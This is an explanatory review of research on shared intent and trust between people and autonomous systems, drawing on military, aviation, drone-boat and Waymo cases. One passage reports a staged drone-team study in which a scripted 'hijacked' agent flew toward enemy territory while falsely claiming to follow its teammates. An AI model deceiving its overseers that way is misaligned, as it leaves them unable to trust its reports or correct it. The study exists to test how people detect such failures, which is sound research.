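# Shared intent and trust between people and autonomous systems

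## What do intent, misperception and trust mean between a person and a machine?

Researchers in human factors, robotics and artificial intelligence study shared intent between people and autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or software agent that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction. People who work with such systems in disaster relief, aviation, driving or military operations have to judge what the system is trying to do, often from its movements alone. Much of the research is based on the claim that if the system communicates what it is trying to achieve and why, people will misread it less often and lose less trust in it when it surprises them.

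Suppose a ground robot is searching a row of damaged houses after a flood. Its human partner tracks it on a map from a nearby truck, and the two have agreed on a route. Halfway along, the robot leaves the route without warning and heads for the riverbank. The partner has a few seconds to work out why, and can press a button to stop the robot.

The robot's turn is not necessarily a fault. The *Summer Study on Autonomy*, a 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, calls a system "autonomous" only if it can put together and select different courses of action based on what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. It calls a system "automated" if its rules permit no deviation. A robot that could never leave its route would be automated by this definition, so an autonomous robot has some capacity to surprise people.

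### Intent, plans and acting together

Intent is the goal a system or person is pursuing, along with the priorities and limits that guide the choice of means. A plan is one way of reaching that goal. Armies have long drawn this distinction. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* says that the purpose of a mission endures while the tasks and methods may change as events unfold. The flood robot's intent might be to find living people quickly, the most exposed first, without entering moving water. If it turned because it picked up a heat signature by the river, it left its planned route to pursue that intent, but a partner who knows only the route will think the robot has made a mistake. Researchers use the term "explicability" for how closely a system's plan matches the plan a person expected, and the turn rates poorly on that measure even if the reason for it is good.

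Stated intent is what a system communicates about its intent, which may not match what drives its behaviour. Shared intent requires that the person and the system pursue compatible goals and that each has a correct belief about the other's goals.

Joint intention theory, a formal account of teamwork, explains why beliefs matter as much as goals. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) imagine two drivers, A and B. A leads the way until B knows how to get home. The convoy can fail even if each driver intends to do his part and knows that the other does too. If A realises that he has no idea where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. The convoy can also collapse even when neither driver has changed his mind. A might make an odd turn, and B might conclude that A can no longer lead and make other plans. Or B might have car trouble but keep driving,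 for fear that A would take his pulling over to mean that he now knows the way.

Their remedy is a definition of joint commitment. Two agents x and y are jointly committed to a goal p, for a reason q, when

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)]

MB means that x and y mutually believe something, MG(p) means that they mutually believe both want p, and □¬p means that p will never come true. So both believe that p has not yet happened, both know that both want it, and a weaker mutual goal, WMG(p), lasts until they agree that p is achieved, is impossible, or no longer has its reason. An agent holds the weak goal if it still wants p, or if it thinks p is achieved or impossible and wants the other to know. An agent that privately discovers success or failure therefore replaces its commitment to p with a commitment to tell its partner, and the partner can take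 silence as a sign that the goal still stands. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe this as accepting some overhead in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

The flood robot's duty to its partner depends on what the two had committed to. If the goal was to search these houses by this route, the robot should have told its partner when it gave up the route. If the goal was to find survivors, that goal still stands, so the definition does not require the robot to announce the turn. A partner who was sure of the robot's commitment could accept the unannounced turn, but few partners would be that sure. Levesque and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, and a robot behind a concrete wall with no radio signal cannot count on that.

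Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, apply the idea of shared intent to robots and define transparency as a method for establishing shared intent and shared awareness. Shared intent covers the system's purpose and the "why" of an action, which they consider as important as the "what". Shared awareness covers the current task, progress, the surroundings and the division of labour. In one of their examples, which is similar to the flood robot, drones searching for people after a tsunami or typhoon would need freedom to leave their flight plans, and a human who did not understand why a drone had done so might override it. This is a design argument, and they report no test of it. They also warn that irrelevant or excessive information can leave people more uncertain than before. It therefore helps to define "transparency" more narrowly, as the degree to which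 a system shows its goals, reasoning and expected results, and to treat shared intent as a possible outcome of transparency.

### Four objects of misperception

A misperception is a false belief that one party holds about the other's state, goal, reasons or abilities. The flood robot's partner might wrongly think that a wheel motor has failed (state) or that the robot has given up and is going back to base (goal). She might be right about the goal but think the robot turned because of an old satellite image, when it was responding to a heat sensor (reasons). Or she might believe it can cross the shallows when it can't (abilities).

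These errors are distinct, but one can cause another. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, describes a search robot that hovers over one spot for a long time to check a victim for signs of life. An observer who thinks it is returning to base suspects a malfunction, so a false belief about the robot's current goal produces a false belief about its state. Lyons therefore separates an intentional model, which covers what the system is for and the broad principles it follows, from models of its task, its analysis and its environment. An operator who knows the robot's purpose may still not know that its sensors work poorly in mountains, or that it draws on a network of ground sensors that someone has compromised.

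The Defense Science Board's six barriers to trust in autonomous systems point the same way, because only one of them directly concerns goals:

- sensing and reasoning unlike a human's
- poor awareness of the system's own condition or its environment
- low observability, predictability, directability and auditability (people cannot see what the system is doing, anticipate it, redirect it or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards)
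- low mutual understanding of common goals
- ineffective interfaces
- learning that changes the system after its initial testing

To illustrate the barrier about goals, the board cites airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the glide slope (the descent path to the runway) while the flight management computer was executing a go-around, which breaks off the landing. A clear display of the computer's goal might have helped the crew to intervene, but it would not by itself have created shared intent, because the two goals were incompatible. The board adds that training people may not be enough and that future machines may need to recognize the operator's goals better, which implies that either the person or the machine can misperceive the other's intent.

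### Trust and its grounds

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. They distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust such a boss with bad news. Stating intent may therefore not always increase trust. A robot that announces it will abandon the search once its battery falls below half becomes easier to predict, but its partner may reasonably trust it less.

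Mayer and colleagues identify three grounds for trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, maps these onto three kinds of information about a machine.

| Ground for trusting a person (Mayer and colleagues) | Counterpart in a machine (Lee and See) | What the robot's partner would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill within a particular domain | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | Does it find people when there are people to find? |
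| Integrity: adherence to principles the truster accepts | Process: how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Does it search by sensible rules? |
| Benevolence: wanting to do good to the truster | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether it is in use as they intended | Is it trying to achieve what I am trying to achieve? |

A statement of intent most directly informs a person's trust in a machine's purpose and, if it includes reasons, in its process. Mayer and colleagues count a match between a party's words and actions as evidence of integrity, so a robot that announces its aims also gives its partner a way to judge its integrity. Announcing aims can reduce trust if the robot then acts differently. Lee and See cite research on managers in which inconsistency between the intentions they conveyed and their actions was particularly damaging to trust. A statement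 has little direct effect on performance, since it cannot improve a sensor, but it can change how people judge performance. A partner may see the same turn towards the river as a navigation error or as good searching, depending on the goal they have in mind.

The hope that known intent will protect trust also draws on Lee and See, who argue that trust based on an understanding of an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. They base this on a study of close personal relationships, which are quite different from relationships with robots. They also report a more relevant experiment, in which operators who read a description of an automated system's purpose began with a high level of trust in that purpose. The experiment concerns initial trust and doesn't show what happens to that trust after a surprise.

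*Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. Under this definition, trust depends almost entirely on ability, so a message about aims would have little effect on it.

A trust violation is an event that breaks a person's expectations of a system and lowers their trust in it. Trust repair is an attempt to restore that trust afterwards, for example by explanation, apology, promise or denial. A statement of intent is instead made in advance, to prevent the turn towards the river from becoming a violation.

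### Reliance and calibration

Reliance is what a person does with the system, such as delegating to it, monitoring it or pressing the stop button. Lee and See insist on distinguishing it from trust. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour (Mayer's "willingness" is a little closer to intention). Other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance, such as workload, the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand, and the time and effort it takes to engage the automation. The strength of the connection also varies with what people think they are relying on. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought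 was another operator, but was actually the same controller. Trust predicted delegation more strongly when people believed they were dealing with a machine.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the trust a system deserves, and overtrust is trusting the system more than that. Lee and See judge what a system deserves by its capabilities. This seems too narrow for a system that chooses its own actions, because a very capable robot that puts its own recovery ahead of the survivors' deserves less trust than its capabilities alone would justify. People may also distrust an AI system that performs well, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), because it acts on a wider range of information than they can see, which causes its goals to diverge from theirs. The flood robot with its unseen heat signature is an example, and stating intent is most useful in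 such cases.

However, good calibration does not guarantee good results. The National Academies cite mixed evidence on whether it improves them, and note that it makes no difference when the person and the machine have closely matching strengths and weaknesses. It can even be sensible to rely on a system that does a task worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

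### The objection that machines have no intentions

Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, argue that a machine cannot be benevolent or malevolent, or have or lack integrity. In their view, any such qualities come from its designers, its goals exist "around the level of" programming, and it has nothing to lose. This leaves only ability, which for a machine means reliability. They therefore recommend that researchers speak of reliance calibration instead of trust calibration, and compare the reliability people perceive with the reliability the system demonstrates.

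Lee and See had already raised the problem, and they give two replies. The first is that automation embodies its designers' intentions, because they build it for a purpose. The second is that people attribute intentions to machines anyway, and do so more as machines become more sophisticated and take on human traits such as speech.

The reply about designers gives people a fact to be right or wrong about. The flood robot chooses its route according to some order of priorities, and its partner can be mistaken about that order whether or not the robot has an inner life. This reply is weaker for systems that learn, because the priorities that drive their behaviour may drift from those the designers had in mind. The reply about attribution explains why a message would affect people at all, but it isn't reassuring, because people's readiness to see thoughts and intentions in robots can lead them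 to overestimate what robots can do, as Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*.

Greenberg and Marble's objection therefore applies more to the word "benevolence" than to stating intent. A reliability score alone would also be incomplete, because a robot can be highly reliable at pursuing a goal its partner does not share. Greenberg and Marble themselves expect people to trust an imperfect system more if they have insight into when, how or why it will fail.

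### From message to reliance

The claim that stated intent helps is really a chain of claims:

message → belief about intent → expectation of the next action → trust → reliance

The message produces a correct belief only if it is true and the partner notices, understands and believes it before she presses the button. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from large language models can be convincing without reflecting the system's internal reasoning.

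Knowing a robot's goal helps a person form an expectation only if it narrows down what the robot will do next. "Find survivors" hardly does this, since the robot could pursue that goal by staying on its route or by leaving it. Knowing the robot's priorities and limits helps more, but even a person who understands all of these may be surprised by the robot's next move if it senses things that the person does not.

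A person who can predict what a robot will do comes to trust it only if she welcomes what she expects. When the robot surprises her, she must also believe that it acted to serve their shared goal, not because of a broken motor or bad judgement. Experiments on unexpected behaviour can test whether people believe this. Trust can lead her to rely on the robot only when she has a real choice and enough time to make it. She may also trust the robot but stop it for another reason, such as a rescue crew working on the riverbank.

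Trust can also rise without the person understanding the machine's intent any better. Lee and See describe trust as ultimately an emotional response that influences analysis more than analysis influences it, and they note that well-mannered software could lead people to expect more of it than it can do. A calm, courteous message might raise the partner's trust and keep her from pressing the button without giving her any correct belief about where the robot is going.

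## How do people and autonomous systems misread each other in joint operations?

The flood robot's partner has a few seconds to guess the robot's goal. Army officers planning a battle together have days, shared training and a written statement of their commander's intent, but in the best-known field study of the subject they still guessed wrong about half the time.

### How well people read each other's intent

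Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, describe a problem that armies share with air traffic control and nuclear power plants. A remote supervisor gives plans to people on the scene. When the plans don't fit the situation, those people have to adapt them by working out what the supervisor intended.

Lawrence Shattuck tested how well officers communicate and interpret intent in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an operation order with a statement of intent, which in Army doctrine is a short account of purpose, key tasks and end state. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders from it. Shattuck gave every company commander two reports of unexpected events. In the first, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the second, it had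 finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected their subordinates to do, and then judged their choices.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses (53%) as matching their intent. Six of those 17 were weak matches. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and arrived at the expected action by coincidence. In the other three, the action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander liked the thinking behind it. Without these six, the rate falls to 11 of 32, or 34%. (Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a US Army Research Laboratory report that retells the study, prints 32%, but Shattuck's own figure is 34%.)

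The weak matches suggest that people who study robots could mistake a lack of intervention for understanding. If the flood robot is right to turn and its partner doesn't press the stop button, an observer would probably conclude that she understood the robot, even though she might have thought it was going back to base. A sender can also be too generous in judging whether a message got through, as three of these responses show.

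Company commanders who matched their superior's intent had generally gone back to the intent statement, and those who failed generally had not. Some of those who failed kept to their assigned task even after a nearby event put the battalion's larger aim at risk. Others understood a term such as "delay" differently from their superior. How long the officers had worked together, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no significant difference, but with only 16 company commanders the study could have missed a moderate effect. Shattuck also did not include a battalion without an intent statement, so his results don't measure how much the statements helped. Holder also cites an Australian analysis by Murphy, who found that shared understanding varied with the complexity of the scenario, so the 34% figure cannot be assumed to hold for robots. It does suggest that a robot's partner may not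 draw the right conclusion from a single well-written message.

### Pilots and cockpit modes

Pilots can misread a flight management system, which is automated rather than autonomous. The system can fly an airliner along a programmed route in several modes, each with its own rules for controlling height and speed. Mode confusion occurs when pilots are wrong about which mode is active, or know the mode but not what it will make the aircraft do.

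Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had considerable airline experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen described pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines' thrust and braking by hand. But below 64 knots the autothrottle is still set to reach take-off thrust, and it pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. When the researchers asked directly about disconnecting it, only three of the 16 realised that they had left something out.

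A clearer statement of intent might have corrected this belief. The cockpit already displays a kind of statement of intent during the take-off roll, when one label shows that the autothrottle is going to take-off thrust and a later one shows that the pilot can now override it. Only five of the 20 pilots expected to see both labels. The name of a mode means little to someone who doesn't know what the mode does, so a better message would say that the throttles will come forward again until the pilot disconnects the autothrottle. The pilot would still have to read and understand that message during an aborted take-off.

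Eight pilots also engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not begin to descend. Later the researchers cut the glide slope signal. This showed mainly as the disappearance of some indications from a display the pilots were looking at, and a few pilots took several minutes to notice. Joint intention theory allows a partner to rely on silence, but this works only if the system reliably signals every change, and pilots can miss a change that is shown by removing information.

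Because Sarter and Woods knew exactly how the system worked, they could compare what pilots believed with what was true, which gives much stronger evidence of misperception than an accident usually does. The results are weak evidence of how often such errors occur on real flights, since the researchers built the scenario to expose them. They also asked pilots about the aborted take-off instead of having them perform it, and some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods suspect that surveys under-report these problems, because the situations that reveal them are rare and pilots may not know about the gaps in their own knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said. In a later paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they put much of the blame on designers who add modes without helping people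 to keep track of them.

### Missile batteries and drone boats

Unlike the autothrottle, which worked as designed, the US Patriot air-defence system misidentified aircraft in two friendly-fire accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

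The soldiers correctly understood that the system was trying to destroy incoming missiles, and they shared that goal. But the system had misclassified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the soldiers believed the classification. A message that the system intended to engage an anti-radiation missile would have accurately stated its intent, but it would also have made the mistake more convincing. The crew had more need to know the basis for the classification, such as the flight path that triggered it, and to have an independent view of the air traffic. When people and a system share both a goal and a false belief, the result can be worse than confusion, because nobody has a reason to hesitate.

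The US Navy's accidents with drone boats in 2025 are harder to interpret. Reuters described two of them in *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China*, published in Dawn (2025). During a test off California in July, one drone boat stalled. While officials were working on the software fault, a second drone boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Video appears to show the moving boat continuing on its course, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025). A few weeks earlier, a drone boat being towed by a crewed support boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water.

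An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment, so there is no public evidence of what anyone believed, though the support boat's crew presumably thought the drone boat on their tow line was inactive. A warning from the drone would have helped them, if it could have given one. But if communication between the two pieces of software had failed, one might have reported that the boat was idle while the other opened the throttle. In the collision, a status report that the first boat had stopped would have been useful, but it would have had to reach the other boat as well as the people.

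### Driverless cars and the highway patrol

Autonomous systems also misread people. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo driverless taxis drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

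Police officers in San Francisco were running a traffic break, using patrol cars to hold back traffic so that debris could be cleared from the road. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes video in which a Waymo car speeds past the other drivers, who had stopped, and tries to get around the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles before it stayed back.

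Waymo has not published how its software interpreted the patrol cars. It may have treated them as slow traffic, or it may have identified them as police without inferring that the officers wanted everyone to stay behind. The officers seem to have understood what the car intended, since its turn signal accurately showed its next move and they stopped it from making that move. The human drivers understood the officers from the manoeuvre alone, but the car needed a message in a form it could act on and did not get one.

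Waymo had recalled its fleet in June, after earlier incursions into construction zones. Freedom Bunker quotes two explanations from the recall filing, and both could apply. The cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or they may have failed to recognise the zone. Intent includes priorities, so the first is a fault in the car's intent, and a message such as "entering the closed lane to avoid a hazard" could have alerted a remote supervisor to it. A car that hasn't recognised the zone could report only that it is continuing on its route, which would sound normal to the supervisor.

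Passengers also have to work out what an autonomous car is doing. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade described riding in a Waymo that sped up in a freeway construction zone in May, with signs and lights around it and police in the distance. He expected to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood. Announcing the exit beforehand might have calmed the passengers, but it would not have made the driving safer.

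In July the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Claims Journal (2026). The examples included cars that blocked ambulances and cars that did not respond to flares or traffic cones.

### Staged failures in drone teams

Researchers at Arizona State University studied misunderstandings between people and a software teammate by deliberately causing them. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) assigned 44 people to 22 teams. The two participants in each team served as navigator and photographer, and worked with a pilot to photograph targets from a simulated drone. They believed the pilot was a software agent, but it was a trained experimenter in another room who followed a script and used a restricted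 vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, over two sessions a week or two apart, and encountered three kinds of failure.

| Failure | What went wrong | What the team had to do | Overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | A display of flight and target information failed | Pass the information by text and get a good photo within 400 seconds | 65% |
| Autonomy | The agent misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team was doing | Keep sending it the correct information | 64% |
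| Hijacking | The agent flew towards enemy territory and denied it | Notice, and alert intelligence by text | 41% |

The hijacking is the closest of the three to a false statement of intent. Cohen, Demir and colleagues analysed the same teams in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, and explain that when teammates corrected the agent, it could claim to be following their directions while it flew on. Only nine of the 22 teams dealt with the hijacking, even though the experimenters had warned the navigators about that waypoint during training. The whole gap cannot be attributed to the lie, because the hijacking came only once, in the last ten minutes of the last mission, when people were tired and had never practised for it. No team faced a hijacked agent that kept quiet, so there is no comparison that isolates the effect of the lie.

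Over the ten missions, the teams got better at handling display failures and worse at handling the agent's failures. Their overall trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale between the two sessions, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). Cohen and colleagues found a clear drop among the photographers, who had to negotiate height and speed with the pilot for each picture and had begun with more trust in it than the navigators had. The agent did keep failing, and teammates who trusted it less after six hours were learning from those failures, so these results don't show that people misjudged it.

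Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, then tried two kinds of training on 30 new teams, with a control group. In coordination training, the agent sent and requested information earlier than usual during one practice mission, so that its teammates would pick up the habit. In calibration training, the agent's behaviour lowered people's expectations of it and encouraged them to persist when it got things wrong. Teams with coordination training photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Teams with calibration training reported steadier trust but performed no better than the control group. At least in this task, more accurate expectations of a teammate may not help much if the right information still arrives late.

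An experimenter played the agent in all of these studies, so they can show how people cope with a machine that misunderstands them, but not how often a real machine would misunderstand them.

### Soldiers who distrusted faulty robots

Field exercises use real machines but allow much less control. In 2020, a US Army platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed robotic combat vehicles that soldiers commanded from inside a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 soldiers, eight of whom worked as the robots' operators and gunners. Four robot crews each went through seven live-fire engagements, worth up to 100 points apiece. Three crews scored 600, 685 and 689 out of 700. (The paper prints the last total as 684, but the seven scores add up to 689.) The least experienced crew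 scored 299.

Despite these scores, the soldiers did not trust the robots. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average and their autonomous capability at 1.43. Gunners gave 3.50 and 2.00, also below the neutral point of 4. This low trust may have been about right. The crews had done many of the tasks by hand, so the earlier scores reflect their own skill at least as much as the robots'. The vehicles also had technical faults, and safety limits kept them slow in autonomous mode.

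Brewer and colleagues suggest that a lack of transparency when things went wrong may have reduced trust further. That is plausible, but the exercise didn't vary what the vehicles displayed, so it can't separate the effects of poor explanation from those of poor equipment. It is more telling that the gunners thought badly of the autonomous driving although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues wonder whether the gunners had picked up the operators' opinion. If so, giving the operator good explanations of the vehicle's behavior might also change the trust of a gunner who never saw them.

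### From an accident to a false belief

Accidents get more attention than trainer sessions, but an accident alone does not prove that somebody misread something. *Perspectives on Human Error* argues that after a failure, people with a stake in the system tend to blame whoever was closest to the event and claim that the system otherwise worked as designed. Saying "the operator misunderstood the automation" can serve the same purpose. Once investigators know the outcome, they can nearly always find a moment when a different belief would have changed it. They also need to show that the person actually held the false belief at that moment, and that a correct one would have arrived in time to matter. The 20 pilots told the researchers what they believed before anything had gone wrong, but the public accounts of the drone boats contain no such record.

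Accident reports also leave out the operations in which nothing happened. Waymo's driving is the best-documented exception. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles in four cities and found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The comparison included only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Only 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles met that standard, and other companies don't have to disclose comparable mileage (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). An autonomous system can therefore have many reported incidents and still have a good safety record.

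Crash rates do not measure how often cars misread people, because a car that tries to pass a traffic break without hitting anyone has misread the officers but does not add to the crash figures. Calculating how often this happens would require knowing how many traffic breaks and lane closures Waymo's cars handled properly, and that number is not public. The incidents do show that these errors happen and that they recurred after a software update meant to prevent them.

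Some of these problems came from equipment faults. The first drone boat had stalled, the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the robotic combat vehicles had trouble with their displays. Repairing the equipment would have helped more in each case than a better message about goals. Stated intent helps most when the equipment works but people still misread it. The autothrottle, for example, would have behaved as designed, but 16 of 20 pilots fought its control of the throttles.

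## What must a system communicate for its intent to be shared?

A message can be accurate and still tell people too little, as the cockpit labels for the autothrottle did. To convey a system's intent, designers have to decide what to put in a message, when to send it and through which channel. They also have to give the person a way to answer, since intent is shared only if the system also identifies the person's goals.

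### How much freedom the robot has

A robot that can only follow its route has little to explain beyond the route. Holder divides what soldiers might ask of a robot into seven types, according to how much the robot has to interpret and how much unstated knowledge it needs. The flood robot's partner might make these requests:

| Type of request | Example | What the robot has to work out |
|---|---|---|
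| Basic command | "Drive to the end of the street." | The exact path |
| Ambiguous reference | "Go behind the parked van." | Which van, and behind from whose viewpoint |
| Performance condition | "Go there quietly." | What counts as quiet on this ground |
| Goal to turn into tasks | "Check these houses for survivors." | Where to look, and how sure to be before moving on |
| Goal to adapt | "Find survivors, starting with these houses." | When something else matters more than the houses |
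| Several people | "Help the boat crew as well." | Whose request comes first |
| No regular human input | "Find survivors in this district until dark." | Which tasks to take on at all |

In the first three types, the partner has told the robot what to do and left it some choice about how. Holder argues that a robot's grasp of intent is only really tested from the fourth type onwards, where it has to go beyond its instructions. The robot's turn towards the river belongs to the fifth, for which Holder's examples include breaking off a task to recover a casualty. (The sixth type concerns the number of people more than the robot's freedom, and he treats it as partly separate.) A partner who thinks the robot can only plan its search of the houses will mistake the turn for a fault, so she needs to know beforehand that it can abandon that search.

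### Purpose, key tasks and end state

In the US Army's format for commander's intent, the robot's statement might read:

> Purpose: find living people before the water rises. Key tasks: search the houses on this street, report anyone found, stay out of moving water. End state: every house checked and every survivor's position sent to the rescue crew.

The partner could tell from this that going to the riverbank might serve the purpose, but not whether a heat signature takes priority over an unsearched house. If anything, the list of tasks suggests that the houses come first.

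Army officers are supposed to write intent statements that are short enough to remember and clear enough for subordinates two levels down, without restricting anyone unnecessarily. In a 1993 study that Holder recounts, Klein collected 97 intent statements and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words and often didn't follow the Army's guidance on content and structure. A robot could easily keep to a fixed format, but someone would still have to decide what the format should include.

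In an experiment by Winner and colleagues (2007), which Holder also describes, some intent statements prescribed particular courses of action, while others listed priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing between them. Explicit priorities led to better shared interpretation and greater adaptability. Holder doesn't report the size of the effect, and the statements came from a human commander rather than an autonomous system. Still, the flood robot example shows why the result is plausible. If the intent statement had included the priority "a person in danger comes before an unsearched house", the partner could have predicted the turn as soon as she heard about the heat signature.

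Soldiers also rely heavily on unwritten expectations, beliefs and values that they absorb from their training and culture. Holder cites a review by Bryant and colleagues, who call this implicit intent. Teams that share less implicit intent have to state more. Murphy's Australian analysis found differences even between allied armies, with US and Australian soldiers giving priority to different parts of an intent statement. A robot and its partner share almost no background, so the robot may need written rules for things that no officer would bother to say, such as always helping casualties first.

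### What the robot knows about itself and its partner

Besides his four models of what a robot should convey about itself (its purpose, task, analysis and environment), Lyons proposes two models of what it should show it understands about the person: a teamwork model, which covers who is responsible for what and how much autonomy the robot currently has, and a human state model, which covers workload, emotion and fatigue. With one sentence for each of the six, the robot's message would be:

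> I search for survivors and will leave my route for a person in danger. I have paused the house search to check the riverbank because my heat sensor picked up a shape the size of a person. The sensor is less reliable near water. I am steering, and you are directing the rescue boat. You have three other alerts open, so I will keep my reports short.

Each sentence could correct a different misperception. If the partner had handed the boat over to someone else an hour ago, the fifth would also reveal the robot's mistake. But nobody could read all the sentences in the few seconds before deciding whether to press the stop button. Lyons expects people to learn much about a robot's purpose and methods of analysis through training, and doesn't suggest sending all the sentences at once.

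Lyons also wants users to know if a robot might override a human instruction, and when and why it would. He says that a robot needs to know its user's goals, but his models of the person have a gap, because a robot could get the division of labour and the user's stress level right and still be wrong about what the user wants.

### Present action, reasons and expected results

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort a system's messages by the kind of understanding they support. They borrow from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, comprehend what they mean and project what will happen next. In the resulting model, known as SAT, level 1 gives the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 gives its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 gives the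 results it predicts, including the chance of failure and any uncertainty. The robot might send:

At level 1, the system reports that it is leaving its route for the riverbank. At level 2, it explains that it has detected a heat signature there and that a person in danger takes priority over searching the next house. At level 3, it predicts that it will arrive in 40 seconds, with a 70% chance of finding a person, and that the house search will finish six minutes late.

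A designer can leave out one of these levels, unlike Endsley's, which build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. That would work well for the flood robot, because "70% chance of finding a person" also shows why it is turning. It would work badly if the robot reported only that it was going to the riverbank and would arrive in 40 seconds, because the operator would not learn why.

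### Ranked goals and limits

A SAT message explains one decision, and may leave the partner no better prepared for the next one. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020) develops a format that Schneider and Michael Miller proposed in 2018. The format sets out how to carry out a task, and people still have to say explicitly what the task is. It contains a ranked list of quality goals, which a system may trade off against one another, and a list of constraints on execution. Each constraint is marked "normal" if it isn't currently affecting the system's behaviour, "enforced" if it is, and "overridden" if the operator has told the system to ignore it. For instance, a pilot has to override a minimum safe altitude to land.

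Schneider designed the format to carry an operator's intent to software agents. Turned round, it would let the robot report its own:

> Goals in order: reach people in danger, search quickly, keep to the agreed route, save battery. Constraints: stay out of moving water (enforced), stay within radio range (normal).

The partner can see that the route comes third, so she should expect the robot to leave it sometimes. The robot would need to send a separate message to tell her where it is going.

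Writing such a list forces designers to be precise. Schneider argues that "operate safely" works poorly as a quality goal because nobody would expect a system to trade safety away and the phrase gives the system little to act on. He splits it into a limit the system must not cross and a preference for staying well away from that limit. For the flood robot, these might be "never enter moving water" and "avoid soft ground near the edge".

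To find out whether operators' priorities are stable enough to use, Schneider had four pilots and three sensor operators fly simulated missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. He paused the simulation at set points in the mission and asked them to rank nine quality goals, such as staying in the air for longer or being able to manoeuvre. He measured the disagreement between two rankings of n goals as

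D = 2 Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / (n² − (n mod 2))

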